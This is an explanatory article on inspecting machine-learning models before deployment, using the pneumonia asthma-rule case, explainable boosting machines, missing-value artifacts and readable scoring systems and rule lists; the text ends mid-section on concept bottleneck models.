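# Inspecting learned models before deployment: glass-box models, explanations of predictions and expert review

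## Why inspect a model that already predicts well?

A machine-learning model is a program that fits its parameters to examples, such as the records of past patients, and then makes predictions about new cases. Developers usually judge a model by scoring its predictions on data held back from training. A good score is evidence that the model has found patterns that recur in data of the same kind. Some of those patterns can still do harm once people act on the predictions, so researchers have developed ways for experts in the field to inspect what a model has learned before anyone relies on it. Researchers do this by building models simple enough to read, explaining models too complex to read, and organising reviews in which specialists decide what to keep, change or reject.

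### The pneumonia project

An early case comes from the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, which researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University ran in the mid-1990s. They wanted to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, put the 1994 cost of treating a case at $7,517 in hospital and at most $421 at home. The plan was to predict each patient's probability of death, admit those at high risk and send the rest home with antibiotics.

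The team tried many kinds of model. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that on one dataset a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, here a patient who did badly, above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

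Logistic regression, a standard method in medical statistics, multiplies each of a patient's features by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is on the scale of log odds:

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the probability of the outcome. To get back from a sum s to a probability, one computes p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A risk of 10% is a log odds of about −2.2. A feature that adds 1 to the sum multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and takes that patient from 10% to 23%; a feature with a negative weight lowers the risk.

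Another method was a rule learner, a program that searches the records for rules of the form "if these findings, then this outcome". On one of the pneumonia datasets, it learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. According to Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, Richard Ambrosino, who was building the rule-based model, noticed the rule one night during training and took it to Rich Caruana because it made no sense to him.

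The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, adds that asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner. If a hospital had used the model to send "low-risk" asthmatics home, those patients would have lost the care that had lowered their risk.

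The researchers hoped to run a clinical trial, and the neural network was a strong candidate for it. According to Caruana and colleagues, they rejected the network and went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could find the negative weight and change it. The researchers knew ways to correct the asthma fault in the network too, but they worried that it might have learned other such patterns that the rule learner had missed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got more aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have noticed.

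### Why the held-out test passes the wrong rule

Even a large test set could not expose a rule this dangerous, because the asthmatics in it had gone to the same hospitals and received the same treatment as those in the training set. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, had taken 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals and split them at random, 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing.

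Write x for what doctors know about a patient on arrival and t for the treatment that follows. A model trained on such records learns

P(death | x) = Σₜ P(death | x, t) · P(t | x)

The last factor is how often the hospitals give treatment t to patients like x. The admission decision requires a different quantity, P(death | x, t = home). The two quantities differ most for patients who get special treatment because of x.

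Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics die when treated in intensive care, that 25% would die if left at home, and that hospitals put all of them in intensive care. A model that gives asthmatics a 5% risk matches the held-out data exactly. If a doctor corrected that risk to 25%, the model's test score would fall. Data on more patients from the same hospitals would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

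In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) tuned the project's rule-based models towards the clinicians' target of a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low-risk. One rule set labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died. This death rate is reassuringly low, but it doesn't show that the group could safely have been sent home. All of these patients had been in hospital, and the count doesn't separate those who would have recovered anywhere from those whose lives were saved by hospital care.

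An experiment that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital could separate them. Cooper and colleagues rule it out as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home.

Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana considers the same model good for a health insurer, which presumably wants to know how asthmatics fare under the care they normally get. A test score doesn't show which question the model will be used to answer.

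### What the project's own papers contain

The 2015 account was written about twenty years after the events, and the papers the team published at the time support some parts of it better than others.

None of those papers prints the asthma rule. Ambrosino and colleagues, whom the 2015 account cites for the rule learner, list asthma among their inputs and give two sample rules, one about young patients with enough oxygen in the blood and one about very low blood pressure. The 1997 paper does not reproduce its rule sets, but each contained between 90 and 427 rules and used between 35 and 44 of the 46 available variables, so asthma may well have been in them. For the 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues list the 22 variables in their final rule set, and asthma is absent from both that list and their final logistic regression. If the rule learner produced the asthma rule, it did so in some other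 run, most likely on the 1997 data. The pattern in those data is well supported, because Caruana and colleagues trained a new additive model on the same 14,199 patients and found it again.

The two AUC figures appear in the 2005 paper, as 0.863 and 0.774, but they come from a different, smaller dataset, with 1,601 patients for training and 686 for testing. The models predicted a "dire outcome" rather than death alone, which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for reasons such as respiratory failure. Of the 79 test patients who had a dire outcome, 57% survived.

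The gap between the two figures is also partly an accident of one fit. Cooper and colleagues trained each model on samples of increasing size:

| Training cases | Neural network | Logistic regression | Rule learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0.836 | 0.818 | 0.814 |
| 800 | 0.862 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| 1,200 | 0.866 | 0.828 | 0.823 |
| 1,601 | 0.863 | 0.774 | 0.851 |

The gap between 0.86 and 0.77 considerably overstates how much predictive performance the team gave up for a readable model. Logistic regression got worse when it received the last 401 cases, and the paper's tentative explanation is the way the procedure selected variables. The rule learner scored 0.012 below the network, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the larger inpatient dataset, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02, according to the 2015 account. In the 1997 comparison,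 which used a different measure, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

The papers also don't mention the rejection of the network. Cooper and colleagues did write in 1997 that a weakness of neural networks is how hard it is for people to see what one has learned or to add medical knowledge to it. The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, treats the network as the best candidate and estimates, with many caveats, that following its advice in emergency departments might save the United States $1.479 billion a year. This is consistent with the later story, because making an estimate from old records, unlike running a trial, puts no patient at risk. Still, the evidence for the decision and the reasons behind it comes from what Caruana and his co-authors wrote afterwards. No one reports having looked for the asthma pattern inside the network either.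 In the 2015 account the network "certainly" learned it, while in his 2017 slides Caruana writes "probably".

The early papers plainly state an assumption that the asthma rule violates. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low one at home. The 2005 study needs a similar assumption, because its network would have sent 394 test patients home and 132 of those had been in hospital. The authors write that they do not know how those 132 would have done without hospital care, but they find the assumption easier to accept because it concerns only patients at very low risk. Asthma is a problem for that defence, because the treatment put those patients into the low-risk group.

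### Faults that a test score does not show

The asthma rule is an example of confounding by treatment, which occurs when doctors treat high-risk patients more aggressively, so those patients do well in the data. Caruana and colleagues suspect it also explains two other patterns in the pneumonia data, where chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appear to lower the risk of death.

People also inspect models to find shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the collected data but not where the model will be used. For example, a model might treat the absence of a blood test as a sign of health because doctors didn't order the test for patients who seemed well. The model would then make mistakes in a hospital that tests everybody.

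Inspecting a model can also reveal artifacts of how the data were recorded. In the graph for heart rate, Caruana and colleagues noticed that 91% of the pneumonia patients had a rate of zero and that nobody had a rate between 40 and 120. They concluded that the database stored normal rates as zero. A table note in the 1997 paper confirms this and adds that the database also stored a zero when the medical record did not mention the heart rate. A model trained on these data therefore cannot distinguish a normal heart rate from a missing one.

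The zeros also complicate the search for shortcuts. Caruana and colleagues found low risk at a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, and took it to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. If so, the model is using a shortcut of the kind just described. But zero could equally stand for a normal result, so the graph may show only that patients with healthy kidneys do better.

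All of these patterns recur in held-out records from the same source, so a model gains by using them.

### Glass boxes, black boxes and explanations

A glass-box model is simple enough for a person to read in full. It might be a short list of rules or a sum of functions that can each be drawn as a graph. A black-box model, such as a large neural network or an ensemble of many decision trees, is too complex to read directly.

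Size is only part of the difference between the rules and the neural network. The 1997 network had about 600 weights, fewer than the 1,040 conditions in that study's largest rule set. But a doctor can pick out one rule and judge it, because it is a statement about patients. A single weight has no such meaning, since it feeds one of eight hidden units that each mix 63 inputs. By 2005 the team was averaging ten networks of 15,104 weights each. A set of 427 rules that vote against one another still stretches the definition of a glass box, because few people could follow the whole vote even though each rule is readable.

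An explanation is global if it accounts for the whole model and local if it accounts for one prediction. In logistic regression, the full list of weights is a global explanation, and the terms that add up to one patient's risk are a local one. Both come directly from the model's computation. For a black-box model, a separate method has to produce an account of the model's behaviour after training, which is called a post hoc explanation.

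Such an account can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how reasonable a pattern or explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful or correct. The asthma rule was faithful to what the rule learner had found but looked absurd, which is why Ambrosino noticed it. If a post hoc explanation of the neural network had attributed an asthmatic patient's low predicted risk to her age and normal blood pressure, a doctor would probably have accepted it, even if the network had relied on her asthma.

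## How does an additive glass-box model work, and what can an expert read off it?

Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so every extra degree of body temperature changes the log odds of death by the same amount. This is a poor description of a sick patient, because very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a function that can take any shape:

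g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as death is its probability. The link function g converts that probability to log odds. β₀ is a constant called the intercept, and each f is the shape function of one feature. A shape function can be drawn as a graph, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the log odds on the vertical axis. The graphs and the intercept make up the whole model. Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line.

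A GAM can't represent an effect that depends on two features at once. In the pneumonia data, risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among cancer patients it was highest for the youngest. A GAM has to add the same amount for cancer at every age. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore added functions of selected pairs of features and called the result a GA2M:

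g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A joint term, which is a function of two features, can still be drawn as a heat map, and few pairs of features need one. Lou and colleagues give the example log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The first part splits into 2 log x₁ + log x₃, so only x₂ and x₃ need a joint term.

### How an EBM learns its graphs

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the current implementation of the GA2M and is part of the open-source package InterpretML. Earlier GAMs often used splines, which are smooth curves. In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) found that functions built from small decision trees were more accurate than splines. Trees produce step functions, which can also show abrupt changes, such as the small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86 in the pneumonia model.

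Training starts from the same prediction for everyone, the log odds of the outcome in the training data. For the pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom died, that is about −2.11. The program then computes each patient's residual, which is the actual outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) minus the predicted probability. At this stage the residual is +0.89 for every patient who died and −0.11 for every survivor.

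*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes the following loop. The program picks one feature, say age, and fits a very small decision tree to the residuals. A tree with two leaves makes a single cut, such as "over 70 or not", and assigns one value to each side. The program multiplies those values by a small learning rate, adds them to the patients' scores, recomputes the residuals and moves to the next feature. Hsiao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 and ran up to 5,000 rounds through all the features, stopping early if 50 rounds in a row brought no improvement on validation data.

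After k rounds, each feature has k trees, and its shape function is their sum:

fᵢ(xᵢ) = η · [hᵢ₁(xᵢ) + hᵢ₂(xᵢ) + … + hᵢₖ(xᵢ)]

where η is the learning rate and each h is one tree. No tree uses more than one feature, so thousands of trees collapse into a single step function per feature. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, describe it as a lookup table with a score for each range of values. An ordinary ensemble of boosted trees doesn't collapse in this way, because each of its trees can mix several features.

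The rotation and the low learning rate keep the order of the features from mattering much when some of them carry the same information. Suppose two blood tests are identical and together should contribute 1 point of log odds. If the program took full-size steps, the first test would get the whole point and the second would have a flat graph. With a rate of 0.01, the first test gets 0.01, the second gets 0.0099 (1% of what is left), and so on until they end up with about 0.503 and 0.497. But each graph now shows only half of the effect, so a doctor who looks at only one will underestimate how much the model relies on whatever both tests measure.

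InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the developers' own description, still presents strict rotation through the features, but this is no longer the default. According to *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, a reference page for the software, the package has since February 2024 mixed in greedy steps at a ratio of ten to one. A greedy step goes to the feature that promises the largest improvement. The package also smooths the graphs in the early rounds. The page warns that graphs may differ from those of older versions, so a hospital that retrains a model after an upgrade may have new graphs to review even if its data haven't changed.

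To get error bars, the program trains the model repeatedly on random samples of the training cases. It averages the graphs and uses the spread between them as the error bar. Caruana and colleagues used 100 samples for pneumonia and drew bars of one standard deviation, because they considered narrower ones unrealistic. The bars show where there are too few patients to estimate the curve precisely. They don't help detect a pattern like the asthma rule, because it appears in every random sample of those records.

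### How the program chooses pairs

With 46 features there are 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs, and a model with a heat map for each would be hard to read. Lou and colleagues devised a test called FAST to rank the pairs. The program first fits the single-feature functions and holds them fixed, so any pattern left in the residuals must come from features acting together.

For each pair of features, FAST makes one cut on each feature, which divides the patients into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and records the lowest remaining squared error. If a GAM underestimates the risk of young cancer patients and overestimates that of old ones, a cut on age and a cut on cancer will separate positive residuals from negative ones, and the error will drop. The program then fits full pair functions only for the pairs with the lowest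 errors.

FAST takes little computation because it uses running totals to get the sum in any quadrant without another pass through the data. On an artificial problem with 10,000 cases, it ranked all the pairs in under a second, while Grove, a method that trains models with and without each interaction, took almost a week. FAST ranked ten of the eleven interacting pairs at the top, but put the eleventh below a pair that doesn't interact. But with 100 features (4,950 pairs), it needed a million cases or more to reach an average precision above 0.7, and it did poorly when there were fewer cases than pairs.

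Correlated features also cause false alarms here. When Lou and colleagues made an irrelevant feature closely track one that took part in a real interaction, FAST could select the irrelevant feature too, but the weight of the false pair shrank quickly during training. They measure this weight as the standard deviation of the term's contribution across patients, so a reader can rank the finished terms and see which ones hardly matter.

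Caruana and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the number of feature pairs in their pneumonia model and got 10. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*, a guide to the package's settings, gives a default of three pairs per feature for classification, which would mean 138 heat maps for the same data. The guide warns that too many pairs make a model less interpretable and suggests dropping the less important ones afterwards.

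### Centring and purification

Different sets of graphs can produce identical predictions, which is awkward for people who read them. Hsiao and colleagues give the example of a model with an intercept of 5 and two terms. Raising the intercept to 8 while lowering one term by 1 and the other by 2 leaves every prediction unchanged. To remove this ambiguity, the program shifts each function until its average over the training data is zero and adds the difference to the intercept. A positive value on a graph then means that the feature contributes more risk than it does on average.

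If someone removed every graph from such a model, it would predict the same risk for everyone. That risk is only approximately the baseline rate, although Caruana and colleagues equate the two. Hsiao and colleagues point out that after centring, the intercept is the average score, which isn't the log odds of the average risk. For example, two patients with scores of −4 and 0 have an average score of −2, which corresponds to a risk of 12%, but their average risk is 26%.

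Pair terms bring a similar problem, because an effect can move between a feature's own graph and a heat map without changing any prediction. Suppose equal numbers of patients fall into these four groups, and the age-and-cancer heat map contributes:

| | No cancer | Cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Younger | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Older | 0.2 | 0.4 |

On average, cancer adds 0.4 in this heat map, and a doctor who looked only at the cancer graph would miss it. Purification moves that 0.4 to the cancer graph. The heat map keeps only what neither feature explains alone, which is 0.1 above or below the sum of the separate effects. Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction*, call this step crucial and credit it to a 2020 paper by Lengerich and colleagues. The 2015 models predate that paper, so their heat maps may still contain some single-feature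 effects.

### Reading the pneumonia model

The GA2M that Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia data, which cover 14,199 patients and 46 features, has 56 terms, shown as 46 graphs and 10 heat maps. It reached an AUC of 0.857 on the test patients, compared with 0.854 for a GAM without pairs, 0.846 for random forests (ensembles of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The readable model did no worse than the others, but the exact order is uncertain. The paper gives no error bars, and if about 11% of the 4,352 test patients died, as in the full dataset, chance alone could shift any one AUC by about 0.01.

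Most of the GA2M's advantage over logistic regression seems to come from the shapes of its curves. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided each continuous feature into ranges, such as ages 55 to 63 and 64 to 68. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

Many of the graphs agree with what a physician would expect:

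| Feature | Where the model places the risk | Medical background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | Low from 36 to 40 °C; adds 1 or more above 41.5 °C | Normal is about 37 °C |
| Breaths per minute | Low from 20 to 28, then rises steeply up to 60 | Normal is 16 to 20 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | Adds up to 1 between 20 and 50 | Normal is 60 to 80 |
| Bands (a type of white blood cell) | Raised above 40%, very high above 80% | A sign of bacterial infection |
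| Blood urea nitrogen | Low below 30, higher from 50 to 200 | Normal is 10 to 20; above 30 may mean kidney damage, heart failure or bleeding |

All the graphs share one vertical scale, so they also show how much each feature matters. Going from age 50 to age 85 adds about 0.6 to the log odds, less than a very high fever does.

The blood urea nitrogen graph also has a low point at zero, where most of the patients are. To read it correctly, a physician has to know that a zero in this database stands for a missing or normal value.

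The same coding distorts the heart-rate graph more, because no patients have recorded rates between 40 and 120. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) trained an EBM on the pneumonia data and found that heart rate adds 0.22 to the log-odds of death in this gap, compared with −0.04 at zero. Very slow and very fast heart rates are both dangerous, and the model carried the high risk across the gap. If a hospital started recording the actual rate for a patient with a healthy pulse of 80, the predicted odds of death would rise by about 30% (e^0.26 ≈ 1.3). As long as staff keep entering zero for normal rates, no patient falls in the gap and the fault does no harm.

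Chen and colleagues expect most other kinds of model to make the same mistake, but with no graph to reveal it. They also write that previous users of the data had not noticed the problem. A table note about zeros, like the one from 1997, is easier to overlook than a flat line of raised risk across the normal range on a graph.

Cancer raises the risk considerably. Caruana and colleagues explain this by noting that lung cancer and some cancer drugs can lead to pneumonia, and that patients with advanced cancer are often bedridden. In one heat map, the youngest cancer patients have the highest risk, and the researchers suggest that these patients had childhood cancers that doctors had not been able to cure. That may be right, but most patients in the data were between 60 and 90, so this part of the map is probably based on few cases, and the heat maps have no error bars. A reader could easily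 accept the explanation just because it sounds medically sensible.

The graphs can't confirm Caruana and colleagues' suspicion that confounding by treatment explains the negative values for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. A shape function gives a feature's contribution with all other terms held fixed, and one of those terms is the patient's number of diseases. If that number includes chronic lung disease, as seems likely, having the disease also raises the patient's score through that term. The negative value might then partly mean that chronic lung disease is less deadly than the average additional illness. To find out, someone would have to look at how hospitals treated these patients. Caruana and colleagues would remove or edit the terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain only if further investigation supported their suspicion.

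### Missing values

An EBM scores each value range separately, so if missing values have their own code, it also shows how patients with a missing value fare. Chen and colleagues use this as a statistical test of whether values are missing purely at random. If they are, these patients should be like everyone else, and their score should be close to zero, the average of every centred graph. A score far from zero means the values are missing for a reason.

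They tried the test on hospital records from which they had deleted some patients' ages. When the deletions depended on the patients' other features, the new test detected the dependence in 89% to 91% of datasets, while Little's test, the standard method, detected it every time. When the deletions were random, the new test raised a false alarm in 8% of datasets with 10% of ages missing and in 0.5% of those with more missing. Little's test had a false alarm rate between 3.5% and 7%. The new test is no better at detection, but its result appears on a graph that the reviewer is already looking at.

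Many data scientists instead fill the gaps with the average of the known values. Chen and colleagues found the effect of this in a graph based on intensive-care records, which plots risk against the P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Risk falls as the ratio rises, as expected, but there is a sudden, deep dip at about 323. The ratio was missing for 60% of patients, often because doctors could see that the patient was getting enough oxygen and didn't measure it. Filling the gaps with the average, 323.6, gave a large group of fairly healthy people a value that indicates impaired lungs. The model therefore assigns the same low risk to patients who really have a ratio of 323. Redrawing the graph can't correct this, because the two groups occupy the same point on it. The modeller has to go back and give the missing values their own code.

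Chen and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for such spikes. It measures how sharply each graph bends and flags unusually sharp bends at the feature's average. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features in the intensive-care data, including heart rate, where the researchers had not spotted the spike by eye.

More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values can make the fault harder to see. MissForest, which predicts each missing value from the patient's other features, and a method that copies values from similar patients both gave healthy patients P/F ratios that were too low. This spread them over the whole range from 0 to 800, where they lowered the predicted risk of people with bad lungs without leaving an obvious dip.

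The researchers also trained EBMs to predict which values would be missing. The models could predict almost perfectly whether sodium was missing (AUC 0.98), mainly from whether bilirubin was missing. This is because the larger standard blood panel that doctors order includes both tests, so a patient with a bilirubin result nearly always has a sodium result too.

Letting the model use such gaps can make it more accurate. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (2024) proves that when the gaps help to predict the outcome, filling them in can lower the best achievable performance, even if every filled-in value is correct. But testing habits differ between hospitals, so the gain may come from a shortcut.

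By default, InterpretML now keeps missing values separate during training, though its documentation warns that this can cause overfitting when only a few values are missing. The setting helps only if missing values are marked as missing. It would not have treated the zeros in the pneumonia data as missing, and it does nothing for missing values already replaced with an average, as Van Ness and colleagues did in 2023 before training an EBM on heart-failure records.

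### Adding up one prediction

The second model in the 2015 paper predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each. Its AUC was 0.783, within 0.001 of that of the best black box they tried and well above logistic regression's 0.752. Because the model had so many features, they explained its predictions for three patients instead of going through it graph by graph.

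For patient 1 the model gives a 93.26% probability of readmission. The six terms that raise it most are:

| Term | Contribution to log odds |
| --- | --- |
| 40 inpatient visits ever | 0.3140 |
| 19 inpatient visits in the last 12 months | 0.3017 |
| 10 inpatient visits in the last 6 months | 0.2780 |
| 4 inpatient visits in the last 3 months | 0.2144 |
| Amoxicillin (an antibiotic) | 0.1990 |
| Verapamil (a heart and blood-pressure drug) | 0.1867 |
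| Sum | 1.4938 |

In the data, 8.91% of patients returned within 30 days, which is a log odds of −2.32. Adding the six terms to this baseline gives −2.32 + 1.49 = −0.83, or a probability of about 30%. The full model predicts a probability of 93.26% for this patient, which is a log odds of +2.63, or 4.95 above the baseline. The six terms account for only 30% of that difference, and probably slightly less, because for a rare outcome the model's intercept tends to lie below the log odds of the baseline rate.

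The other 3.46 points come from terms the paper doesn't show. None of them can contribute more than the sixth term's 0.1867, so at least 19 more terms must raise the risk. Caruana and colleagues say that usually fewer than 100 terms are relevant to any one patient. A doctor could read through a list that long, but it would take some time.

Four of the six terms count overlapping visits. The 4 visits of the last three months are also among the 10 of the last six months, the 19 of the last year and the 40 overall. Together, these four terms contribute 1.11 points for what a doctor would call one fact, that the patient keeps coming back. For patient 2, the six largest terms are all drugs used in chemotherapy or to treat its side effects, and a doctor will see at once that this patient is in aggressive cancer treatment. The paper says these six terms triple the odds of readmission, but they add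 up to 1.54, which multiplies the odds by e^1.54, or about 4.7.

A list of the largest risk-raising terms leaves out the terms that lower risk. Patient 3's risk is 8.73%, slightly below the baseline, yet the six listed terms are all positive and together add 0.20 to the log odds. The unlisted terms must therefore lower the log odds by about 0.22 in total. Even someone who knows the model well can misread a term. Caruana and colleagues describe the second term on Patient 3's list as a benign tumour, although its label in the model is "malignant adenomatous neoplasm".

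### When the model is too long to read

The complete readmission model has 4,456 terms. At one minute per term, an expert would need 74 hours to look at them all once. If every feature has its own graph, 500 of the terms are heat maps of feature pairs, which FAST chose from about 7.8 million possible pairs using data from fewer than 200,000 patients. Lou and colleagues had found that FAST does poorly when there are fewer cases than pairs, so it is doubtful that these are the 500 pairs that matter most.

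One solution is to build a smaller model. Hsiao and colleagues used five features to predict where the ground would spread sideways in an earthquake, and their EBM has 15 functions. Van Ness and colleagues started with 1,590 features and ran a selection program before training, partly because the model splits importance among correlated features. Mitchell and colleagues designed a few measurements of satellite images of storm clouds that reflect how meteorologists recognise a severe storm. Their model was less accurate than more complex ones.

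If the model has to stay large, Caruana and colleagues advise sorting the terms by importance and starting at the top. The order depends on the measure of importance. Lou and colleagues use the standard deviation, which gives higher ranks to features that many patients share. For example, the term for a condition that only 1 patient in 200 has and that lowers the log odds by 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A feature that splits the patients in half and changes the log odds by only 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.1 and ranks higher. An expert who worked down the list and stopped early could miss the rare condition, although a mistake there would cut a patient's predicted odds by more than half. Caruana and colleagues also suggest ranking terms by the largest contribution each can make for any single patient, which would put the rare condition first.

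## Which other models can be read, and does readability cost accuracy?

Additive models suit continuous measurements such as temperature and blood pressure. Doctors and parole boards have often preferred models they can memorise or work out on paper, and programs can now learn such models from data.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives a whole number of points for each finding, and a table turns the total into a risk. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an early one from criminology, the 1928 Burgess model, which raised a prisoner's predicted chance of violating parole if he was a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Because the model lists these factors openly, people without statistical training can see the prejudice in it.

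Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also gives a modern example, a model that the program RiskSLIM learned from criminal records. The model predicts whether police will arrest someone within three years of release. The right-hand column adds up the points for a 45-year-old man with twelve prior arrests, one of them for breaking a local ordinance (a town or county by-law).

| Finding | Points | This man |
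| --- | --- | --- |
| At least two prior arrests | +1 | +1 |
| A higher threshold of prior arrests | +1 | +1 |
| Prior arrest for a local ordinance | +1 | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 | 0 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | 2 |

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

His score of 2 means a risk of 73.1%. The risks follow the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − 1))), so the model is a logistic regression with whole-number weights.

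An expert checks each threshold, each sign and the size of each step. If the same man had left prison at 39, he would have scored 3, a risk of 88.1%, so turning 40 lowers his predicted risk by 15 percentage points. A parole officer may agree that people offend less as they age and still object to a sudden drop at 40. The expert should also check the outcome, because an arrest depends on where police patrol as well as on what people do. The point for by-law arrests may partly measure how closely police watch a neighbourhood.

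RiskSLIM chooses the points bⱼ by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ · (number of features with points)

where xᵢⱼ is feature j of person i, yᵢ is +1 if police arrested that person and −1 if they did not, and every bⱼ is a whole number from −10 to 10. (Rudin's printed formula omits yᵢ, apparently by mistake.) The first part measures how badly the scores fit the data, and λ sets how much the fit must improve to justify another line on the card.

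With only ten features and 21 possible point values for each, there are 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, ways to assign points. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build such a card by hand. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression is quick but tends to give inaccurate models. RiskSLIM rules out large groups of possible cards at once and, for a moderate number of features, finds the best or nearly the best card within a few minutes.

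### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is easier to follow than the hundreds of voting rules in the pneumonia project, because the first rule that fits a case decides it. Rudin prints one that the program CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida, to predict arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
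3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An expert can check a list like this by inventing people and seeing which prediction each one gets. A 19-year-old man with a clean record is predicted to be arrested, which a judge might find unacceptable whatever the statistics. A woman with three prior offences gets "no arrest" at 20, "arrest" from 21 to 23 and "no arrest" again at 24. This pattern has no obvious criminological reason. It probably arose because a separate rule for the few women under 21 with such a record would have reduced errors too little to justify a longer list.

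CORELS explicitly trades accuracy against length by minimising the share of training cases that the list gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, each extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. The program also proves that no other list built from the same conditions scores better on this measure, which took under a minute for the Florida data.

A decision tree is similar, but it branches, so different cases are tested on different questions. Older programs such as CART, from 1984, grow a tree one condition at a time and then prune it. Rudin writes that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. When one of them produces a poor tree, nobody can tell whether the search failed or no short tree fits the data. An optimal search settles that question, at least for the training data.

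*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) recommends rules and trees for fairly clean data in which several categories act together. It recommends additive models for continuous data with at most pairwise interactions, such as large sets of medical records.

### Additive models with other kinds of curve

A neural additive model trains a separate small neural network for each feature and adds up their outputs. The weights are as unreadable as in any other network, but each network has a single input, so anyone can plot its output across the feature's range. The expert then reads the same kind of graph as in an EBM. The curves tend to be smoother than those produced by trees, so a sudden dip like the one Chen and colleagues found at an average P/F ratio might be harder to spot.

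GAMs and GA2Ms both handle interactions awkwardly. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of bicycle rentals, which peak at commuting times on working days and around midday on days off. A GAM averages the two patterns into one curve, while a GA2M spreads the effect of the hour over a curve and seven heat maps. The paper proposes a conditionally additive local model (CALM), which draws one curve for working days and another for days off.

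On these data, the CALM closed 83% of the gap in test error between the GAM and the GA2M. Across 24 datasets, it never did worse than a GAM, and it matched or beat an EBM with pair terms on more than half. In a 25-person study, participants answered questions more accurately from its curves than from heat maps.

The separate curves can still mislead. In the bicycle model, the hour also determines which temperature curve applies, so the prediction can jump at a time when the hour's own curve is smooth. The designers mark such places with a dotted line, which a reviewer has to look for.

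### Concepts and prototypes in images

None of these models helps much with photographs, because a pixel means nothing by itself. Two designs are meant to make part of an image classifier readable.

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first estimates a list of named concepts, such as "brown wing" or "striped throat", and a simple second model predicts a bird's species from those estimates alone. An expert can read the weight of each concept, correct a wrong estimate and see how the prediction changes.

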